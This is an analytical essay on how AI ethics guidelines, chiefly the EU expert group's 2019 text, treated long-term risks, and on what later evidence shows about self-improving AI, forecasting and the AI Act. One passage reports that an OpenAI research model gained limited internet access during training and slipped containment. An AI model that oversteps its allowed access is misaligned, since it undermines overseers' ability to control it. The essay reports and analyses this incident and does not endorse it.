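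Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that both sides use the same method to assess risks, rather than unite around a common cause. They place AI risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact, like those companies use. In their tentative version, human extinction through runaway AI has low likelihood and very high impact, while bias has extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. A drafting group could list extinction and record that it tolerates the risk for now. If members entered their own estimates, readers could also see how much the members disagreed.

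Some people would still refuse to take part. Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender, who said people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. They also acknowledge that some critics see choosing which risks to assess as political in itself, so for them, putting a risk on the matrix would already concede too much.

### Separate documents

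Drafters can also split the subject between two documents. The guideline for hospitals and employers would cover the systems they use, and a sentence on its first page would refer readers to another document, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for the risks of more advanced systems. Hospitals would get a shorter checklist, and specialists could discuss loss of control at length without having to persuade everyone who signed the guideline.

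This arrangement would match how researchers already work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They sorted papers by keywords, which may exaggerate the separation, because the two fields sometimes use different names for similar problems. For instance, work on making models understandable is usually called "transparency" in ethics and "interpretability" in safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers and put 95.4% of them in a category they call "disengagement".

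Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each side pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other only politely. This allows broad coalitions, but both sides can miss problems that concern them both. For example, if thousands of doctors consult a general-purpose chatbot, safety specialists might test whether it helps people make weapons, and hospitals might check it for bias and privacy. Both might overlook what happens if an update changes its medical advice everywhere on the same day. Few people may be in a position to notice such gaps, since Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

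Publishing two texts makes the disagreement visible, but nobody has to decide how much attention each subject deserves. Supporters of covering long-term risks may also suspect that the second text will never appear, since promising a document is much easier than writing one. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to concentrate on accountability instead of AGI. Someone who shares their view could object that a separate report on advanced AI would still draw experts and money towards the wrong questions.

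Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer "critical bridging", in which the two sides write down where they disagree and then work on the problems they share. Only 59 of the papers did this. A guideline could do it by including a paragraph with each side's best reasons. The EU draft of 2018 came fairly close. It acknowledged the disagreement and explained the worries, but covered the sceptics' case in less detail.

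### Reopening the text

Finally, drafters can leave distant risks out for now but commit themselves to reopening the text, either on a fixed date or when AI reaches a stated capability. The EU group recommended "regular assessments" but did neither. A stronger clause, written in 2019, might have been:

> The group will revise this guideline by the end of 2021, or within three months of an AI system completing a month-long software project without human help.

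Sceptics have little reason to refuse a capability trigger, a clause that takes effect only if a specified capability appears, because anyone certain that it never will should expect the clause never to apply. Worried members get a promise without having to persuade the sceptics first. This compromise hides the disagreement less than an unexplained duty does, because events can show who was right.

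That works only if the members agree on the test beforehand. "When AGI appears" would be useless to a group that disagreed about whether AGI was a coherent prospect. Even a precise test can fail if people do not think passing it matters. A trigger based on the Turing test, for example, would not have changed Floridi's mind.

AI companies already use triggers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer must, for example, tighten security if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical or biological weapons. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks with capability thresholds. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing a model had crossed a threshold.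 A clause that required proof would have had no effect in the uncertain cases, so drafters need to say what happens when the evidence is unclear.

Training computation is much easier to measure than capability. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. But training computation is only a proxy for capability. If developers halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, then after four years they would need only a sixteenth as much, and an equally capable model could stay far below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that such thresholds also ignore the computation a model uses when it runs.

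Companies may also plan around a fixed threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) compares this with banking, where regulators saw strategic behaviour around fixed thresholds, and recommends thresholds that move with the pace of progress. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends thresholds that officials can readily update. In a consensus document, however, members could disagree over each update.

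People who expect rapid progress also object that the trigger may come too late. A company's commitment can specify in advance what it will do, whereas a review clause only starts another round of drafting. Suppose officials need three months to confirm that a system has reached the capability and nine months to revise the text, the time the EU group had for its guidelines. If companies need another year to change their practices, the trigger would have to come at least two years before the danger.

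A fixed review date avoids disputes about whether a review is due, but it does not ensure that the review changes anything. If the members still disagree, the old text stays in force. Drafters could instead make the guideline expire unless they renew it, but supporters of its rules on bias and privacy would reasonably object to putting those rules at risk.

A trigger can also lose its purpose in the same way as the shutdown duty. An official who finds an unexplained clause about month-long software projects may think it an odd technical detail and delete it. To prevent that, the drafters would have to say why they chose that capability, which would take at least a sentence about the risk they had agreed to leave out.

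## Whether the concerns called unrealistic in 2019 have come about

In the final EU guidelines of 2019, the expert group wrote that many people considered its examples of longer-term concerns unrealistic. The December 2018 draft had explained three of those examples: self-improving AGI, artificial moral agents and artificial consciousness. Developments up to December 2026 provide a lot of evidence about self-improving AGI, less about moral agents and hardly any about consciousness.

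### Machines that help build their successors

The 2018 drafters pictured a system that rebuilt itself. Companies now take a less dramatic approach, using their current models to help build the next ones. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, while people still set the goals.

Research requires judging which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, as well as writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment separately from coding, using eight open-ended tasks from AI development, such as selecting training data. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second AI system wrote the code and ran it. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. Every attempt had a budget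 of 40 hours on one high-end chip.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result for which an expert needed 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed so much between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, with the efficiency of leading models doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

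In the same tests, models have become much faster at reaching expert-level results. The quality of their final results, however long they took, has improved more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months with no clear change of pace.

The tests also show that this is far from unsupervised self-improvement. People chose the problems and gave the models a score measuring their performance. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at distinguishing a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

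None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the scientific literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this is weak evidence that people are more inventive.

Choosing what to work on is a different skill, and models seem weaker at it. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared their research proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. However, a model with better ideas than the scientists would also have scored badly on this test. Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 paired safety research proposals, in August 2026. Researchers agreed with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time and models about 60%, while guessing would give 50%.

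The EU drafters' claim that all AI worked within single domains is now out of date. Their claim that AI needed trained people to specify its targets still describes most of this research fairly well.

### How much faster AI research has become

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has examined the effect inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team studied internal data on models, computing and staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

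The public figures are consistent with an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore confirm that some acceleration is likely, but they must trust METR for much of the case that progress has doubled.

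If progress really has doubled, AI must be helping the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models improve through more training computation and through better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.
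2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to √(labour × computation). With computation fixed, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace.

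Cotra estimates a factor of about ten but calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. The result depends heavily on step 2. If labour counted for two thirds of discovery instead of half, tripling the rate would take only about five times the labour.

Cotra, whose median forecast in 2020 was about thirty years, now writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that nothing slows the process down. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by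 mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Even on this schedule, people were still leading the research in late 2026.

### Control over research models

Nobody has reported a system that drifted away from human values while rebuilding itself, a concern in the 2018 draft, but developers have had trouble containing the models they are training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

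Containment failed in this case at OpenAI, one of the best-funded laboratories, but staff could still stop the work and did, so it was not a full loss of control. People who share Dignum's view can reasonably call it a failure of governance, since a company had built and supervised the environment. Those who worry about loss of control can reply that the company was trying to contain the model, unlike an operator who carelessly gives an agent too many permissions.

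During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, may continue. For now, OpenAI only aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The request for safety conditions that the EU group cut in 2019 was much vaguer, but a leading developer now asks for something similar, so it is hard to argue that the request concerned an imaginary activity.

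### Artificial moral agents

The EU drafters wrote in 2018 that no artificial moral agents existed. Whether any exist now depends mostly on the definition.

In the TasteVal tests, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. Developers train models to refuse certain kinds of request, so a refusal that looks like a moral judgement may reflect that training without any judgement in the sense a philosopher would require. Someone who defines a moral agent by its behaviour could say that simple moral agents are already in use, while someone who requires understanding or free choice could say that none are.

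The drafters' practical worry about keeping responsibility with people can be addressed without settling whether an AI system can be a moral agent. If a hospital's AI system refuses to draft a treatment plan and a patient suffers as a result, the hospital, the developer and the doctor may each blame another. Lawyers would have to work out who was responsible whether or not the refusal counted as a moral judgement. In 2019 a drafter could have dropped the term "artificial moral agent" and still asked who is responsible for a system's refusals, which would have avoided part of the group's longest argument.

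### Artificial consciousness

Less has changed since 2019 on consciousness than on the other concerns. There is still no widely accepted theory of consciousness, and greater capability does not settle whether a system is conscious. A model's own reports are also poor evidence, because language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings and could produce such descriptions without feeling anything.

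In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues went through several scientific theories of consciousness one at a time, derived a list of indicators from them, and checked AI systems against it. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. They assumed that consciousness comes from performing the right kind of computation, so anyone who thinks it requires a living body can reject the whole list.

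Companies have begun to respond to the uncertainty. Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025 and later that year let some of them end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, took nearly the opposite view in August 2025. He argued that developers should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would be misled into demanding rights for it. Both Anthropic and Suleyman treat the subject as a present matter of product design.

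The fear that machines might suffer has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted. But Metzinger's worry about scale looks stronger, because companies now routinely run many copies of a single model at once. If such a model could suffer, there would already be many cases.

### Did experts expect too much or too little?

A drafter in 2019 had to rely on forecasts, so it matters which way forecasters tend to err. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of his comparisons. FrontierMath tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench Pro tests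 programming, and the time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% reliability.

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
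| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Within two years, their median estimate had proved wrong by about 28 years.

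Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in finding that sceptics underestimated progress. But he counts himself among those who underestimated it, and the errors are too large for a favourable choice of examples to explain all of them. He thinks he went wrong partly by assuming that a recent acceleration would fade. That assumption was reasonable, and similar to Floridi's warning that exponential growth often levels off, but it was wrong over this period.

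The pattern does not hold for every prediction about AI. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Enthusiasts' predictions have fared worse on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks high-profile public predictions. By August 2026 it had graded five predictions and counted four as failures, including claims that AI would write 90% of code and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five high-profile claims are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. The two records also conflict less than they seem to, because the website counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its deadline, while Todd observes that what company leaders promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

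People close to the subject made the same mistake as the forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Even the EU draft's passage on longer-term concerns seems to have underestimated how soon they would matter.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Forecasts of AI capability can be checked, but estimates of catastrophic risk are much harder to test, and they vary with who is asked and how.

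The best-known figure, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, made headlines in January 2024 and comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers by the organisation AI Impacts. Scientific American criticised the survey in an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method.

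A survey by University College London used open questions instead. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts the two methods and argues that asking researchers for the probability of a predefined disaster steers them towards extreme outcomes. When researchers are asked what worries them, they mention misinformation, job losses and surveillance. The objection has some force, but the two results are compatible. A researcher could think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still name misinformation first, because it is already happening. Answers to an open question are a poor guide to how likely researchers think a rare event is.

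In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low. They also thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Looking ahead, Mowshowitz writes that everyone will probably die if full automation of AI research arrives as fast as the extrapolations suggest. Dignum rejects all such probabilities as mere opinions.

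METR and Mowshowitz were partly answering different questions. METR was judging models that existed in July, while Mowshowitz was judging a process that might produce much stronger ones. A low risk from today's models is weak evidence about the risk from their successors, particularly if models improve faster than people can test them. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

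The researchers who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics by 28 years belong to the same profession as those who gave the 5% figure. That is a reason to distrust the figure, but not to assume it is too low, because someone can underestimate how fast a technology will improve and still overestimate how much harm it will do.

### What fast progress does and does not change

The chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI is the chance that somebody builds such a system multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. Suppose that in 2019 a drafter put the first chance at 5% within twenty years and the second at 2%, making the overall risk 0.1%. If the drafter now puts the first at 80% and still puts the second at 2%, the overall risk is 1.6%, sixteen times as high.

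A second drafter might have agreed about the 5% but put the danger at only 0.01%. The same change of mind about progress also raises that drafter's estimate sixteenfold, from 0.0005% to 0.008%, which is still small enough that many people would leave it out of a guideline. Fast progress raises both drafters' estimates without bringing them much closer to agreement.

It therefore seriously weakens an argument like Floridi's, which rested on the first probability being negligible. It weakens Dignum's much less, since that argument is mainly about the second probability and about who would be responsible. There is less evidence about the second probability. OpenAI's pause shows that containment can fail, and METR's review suggests that the models of July 2026 were not very dangerous, but neither provides much evidence about far more capable systems.

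People who wanted the passage cut in 2019 can also say that they judged it by what was known at the time. This is fair on timing, since hardly anybody predicted how fast AI would advance in the following years. But the draft's requests for research funding and safety conditions made sense even if AGI was very far away.

It is harder to say whether the guidelines were the right place for those requests, since few of their readers could have acted on them. The drafters would probably also have misdescribed the problem, because they pictured a machine rewriting itself, while the current acceleration is happening through companies, their staff and their data centres. Detailed rules from 2019 would have needed rewriting by 2026, but a short request that developers document the risks of automating their own research would still apply.

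## Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms, and whether guidelines change anything

Two of the disputes over guidelines are more about how people react than about the technology. Critics of long-term material argue that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Supporters assume that a guideline's content affects what developers and legislators do later. Researchers have tested parts of both claims.

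### What headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the distraction argument directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

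Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines affected the average ratings. In the table, "significant" means that a result passed a statistical test corrected for the number of hypotheses.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28, significant (February) | +0.25, significant |
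| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18, significant (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant (May) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significant (May) | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. The only sign of this was the drop of 0.42 in May, which did not recur in the larger June study. That study had no British participants, though, so it cannot rule out an effect in Britain. Participants in June considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

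Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Participants can also raise every rating at once, while a ministry with a fixed budget has to choose what to fund. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals. The review says the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention, and it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

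Warnings of catastrophe would need a large audience to crowd present harms out of public debate, and in 2025 they did not seem to have one. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news media in 27 countries, found that existential risks were a small but not insignificant part of the coverage. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group, while jobs and children mobilised them most. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the best-known warnings of extinction and rose in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to AI. The researchers say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they might have preferred existential risk to do better.

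### Officials, funders and researchers

For guidelines, officials' actions matter more than newspaper readers' opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, when prominent warnings of extinction were multiplying. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Across the two surveys, majorities favoured stricter privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers (76%) and audits of hiring software for bias (52%).

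State legislators similarly introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, 440% more than in 2022. Many of the 14 that became law dealt with specific uses such as policing, profiling and deepfakes in political advertising. Nobody knows what legislators would have done without the warnings, and the success of ChatGPT probably drove much of the increase. But so much new activity on present harms makes it unlikely that the warnings were a strong distraction.

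Critics have better evidence from Britain. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), a House of Lords committee complained in February 2024 that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee wanted more deliberate attention to near-term risks and a more positive vision of AI's opportunities. Antoniou, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, summarises the complaint mainly as a warning about missed opportunities, so the committee only partly sided with people worried about bias.

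A year later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He assigned bias to other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but did not state their budgets, so it is unclear whether this work gained or lost money. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. The government had narrowed the institute's remit to security threats, which included present harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse as well as more distant threats.

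Warnings of extinction do not appear to have cut off foundation money for work on present harms, at least at first. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $0.57 million over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for similar work. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so these figures are weak evidence about later years.

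Research attention has shifted much more visibly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) worked with Serena Oduro and used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed at roughly 5 to 7%. At the machine-learning and language-processing conferences alone, the ethics share fell to 4.2%.

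Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics. Safety papers have overtaken ethics papers in number, but ethics papers also nearly quadrupled over the same period. They might have grown faster without the competition, but a count of papers cannot establish that. Most of the growth in safety also came from outside research on catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, all of which companies selling chatbots have reasons to want whether or not they fear extinction.

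The content of the papers supports Silva's argument better than the counts do. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and none named Black communities. Silva also points out that most AI companies' safety frameworks require action when a model could help someone make a weapon but have no equivalent requirement for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. This is the clearest institutional evidence for the critics, although the same companies may handle discrimination under other policies. Ethics guidelines, by contrast, are mostly about present harms. Jobin and colleagues found them converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy, so a paragraph on catastrophe would be a small addition.

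### Whether a code changes what developers do

What guidelines cover matters less if nobody acts on them. In 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) presented 11 dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that its culture was based on the ACM code, and they saw a short version with access to the full text.

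The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the decisions, among students or professionals. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

The experiment was too limited to show that codes don't work. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code added to a general appeal to ethics. Some dilemmas were too easy for a code to help with. For example, only one of the 63 students would have taken sensitive data home on a personal drive. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others, but even that gap could be due to chance after correction for the number of tests.

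Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, but others found no effect. McNamara and colleagues tested a code for individuals, whereas the EU guidelines also address organisations, which can build a guideline into their purchasing rules or require staff to complete its checklist. An experiment on people's private reactions to a text can't measure these effects.

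A side result is more useful to drafters. One dilemma resembled the scandal over Volkswagen's software, which reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while the other students were significantly more willing. The researchers suggest that linking decisions to examples from the news may influence developers more than a code does. But they did not control which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Only one professional mentioned the scandal. Still, the result gives some support for putting memorable real cases in guidelines.

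### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Guidelines have had a clearer effect on law. Hatz and colleagues mention that AI guidelines from the city of Seattle helped to shape Washington state law. The European case is much better documented. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis, traces it through a series of official texts:

1. In April 2019 the expert group published its guidelines, with seven requirements. These covered human oversight, the robustness of systems, privacy, transparency, fair treatment, effects on society and the environment, and who answers for a system's results.
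2. Later that year, in its policy recommendations, the group asked the EU to regulate AI according to risk.
3. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that proposed obligations for high-risk systems. Several of them, including human oversight, transparency and robustness, match the group's requirements.
4. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act and cited the group's work in its explanatory memorandum.
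5. In June 2023 the European Parliament copied all seven requirements into an amendment, as criteria for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. Negotiators kept the duty to carry out an assessment but dropped the list.

Legislators also revived parts of the abandoned red lines. Metzinger and Bergmann had listed red lines on four subjects before the group softened them, and legislators eventually treated each subject differently.

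| Proposed red line | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Article 5 bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages |
| Automated identification by face recognition | Article 5 bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes, threats to life and missing people |
| AI systems in disguise | No ban, but people must normally learn that they are dealing with an AI system |
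| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which does not cover military uses |

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, but legislators extended the ban to companies. The law is stricter on social scoring than the group's December 2018 draft, which suggested only an opt-out.

Longer-term concerns entered the law by another route, through rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks. The Commission's proposal had no dedicated rules for these models. It sorted systems largely by intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and a model that can write essays, code and legal advice has no single purpose. Gornet records that the French presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, proposed regulating them. France held the presidency in the first half of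 2022. By the political agreement of December 2023, the text had obligations for general-purpose models and further ones for those posing systemic risk, which a Code of Practice later set out in detail. In a recital, legislators listed models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks to consider, which is close to one of the worries the expert group had reduced to a footnote. They made no rules about artificial consciousness.

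### Whether a fuller text would have mattered

If the group had kept its explanation of self-improving AI and its request for safety conditions, officials drafting the AI Act would have had an approved text to borrow from. Officials borrowed readily from the guidelines, and the phrase "trustworthy AI" appeared in every major EU document on the subject that followed. Rules for general-purpose AI might then have been in the 2021 proposal, and the people who sent the Commission more than 300 comments could have responded to them. Instead, negotiators settled the final package in a three-day session in December 2023.

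But the Commission adopted the group's ideas selectively. The group had also asked for a precautionary approach in its policy recommendations, and according to Gornet the Commission toned this down. It then based the Act on product-safety law, which the group had not suggested. So an idea in the group's texts was not guaranteed a place in the law, and the ban on social scoring shows that an idea could also be restored after the group had weakened it. The long-term passage would in any case have been hard for legislators to use, because even the full version did not define a general-purpose model or set any duty for the company selling one.

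New technology is a simpler explanation for the change. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that one model could handle many kinds of text, and in November 2022 ChatGPT made this obvious to the public. Governments that were not bound by the EU guidelines acted at about the same time. In 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety, the US president issued an executive order on AI, and China put an AI law on its legislative agenda. A common cause like new technology explains this pattern better than anything the expert group wrote or left out. But ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation, because the French presidency made its proposal months before ChatGPT was released.

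A fuller text in 2019 therefore probably would not have determined whether the EU regulated general-purpose models, but it might have brought the rules into the negotiations earlier and given people more time to criticise them.

The missing use cases may have mattered more. The Act relies on technical standards to make its general requirements specific, and Gornet found that the standards on fairness are themselves general and often repeat ethics guidelines. She recommends refocusing them on particular uses, which is roughly what the expert group had promised to do in its four use cases. Those cases would have given the standards' writers a starting point. But she also thinks the writers keep to generalities to avoid hard choices about values, and they could have ignored an example about insurance premiums for the same reason.

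Supporters of covering catastrophic risks can cite this evidence to argue that a short passage on them is unlikely to make the public care less about bias, and that legislators reuse official wording. They have little basis for promising that it will change what developers do. Opponents can point to institutions with narrow remits, and to a ban on social scoring that became law even though the guidelines had not demanded one. They will find it harder to argue both that guidelines change nothing and that a paragraph on catastrophic risks would do serious damage.

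If guidelines have most of their effect through later laws, legislators are the most important readers of such a passage. Drafters would help legislators more by defining the systems of concern and proposing a duty for the companies that build them than by adding another question to a developer's checklist.

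## How consensus drafting removes contested material

Legislators can reuse only the wording that remains after drafting. Drafters may cut a passage on long-term risk for at least six reasons: a lone objector, a threat to leave, commercial interest, the group's mandate, a deadline, or the interests of states. Comparing successive drafts can help identify the reason, because each tends to change a text in a different way.

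### One objection is enough

Under consensus, a clause stays in the draft only if nobody objects to it. If each of *n* members independently objects with probability *p*, the chance that nobody objects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the EU group's 52 members, that chance is about 35% when *p* is 2% and about 7% when *p* is 5%.

The table adds two other sizes. The Commission's expert group on labour markets had nine members, and the UN General Assembly has 193.

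| Members | Each objects with probability 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 96% | 83% | 63% |
| 52 | 77% | 35% | 7% |
| 193 | 38% | 2% | 0.005% |

Under majority voting, the same clause would almost always pass. If each member of a group of 52 had a 5% chance of objecting, two or three would object on average, and it would take 26 to defeat the clause.

Real members do not object independently, because companies compare notes and academics in one field often share the same doubts. If the 52 members formed four blocs of 13, and each bloc independently objected together 5% of the time, every member would still be 5% likely to object, but the clause would survive 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Members also differ in how likely they are to object. If 51 members would always accept the clause and one would always refuse, the average probability of objecting would be just under 2%, but the clause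 would never survive.

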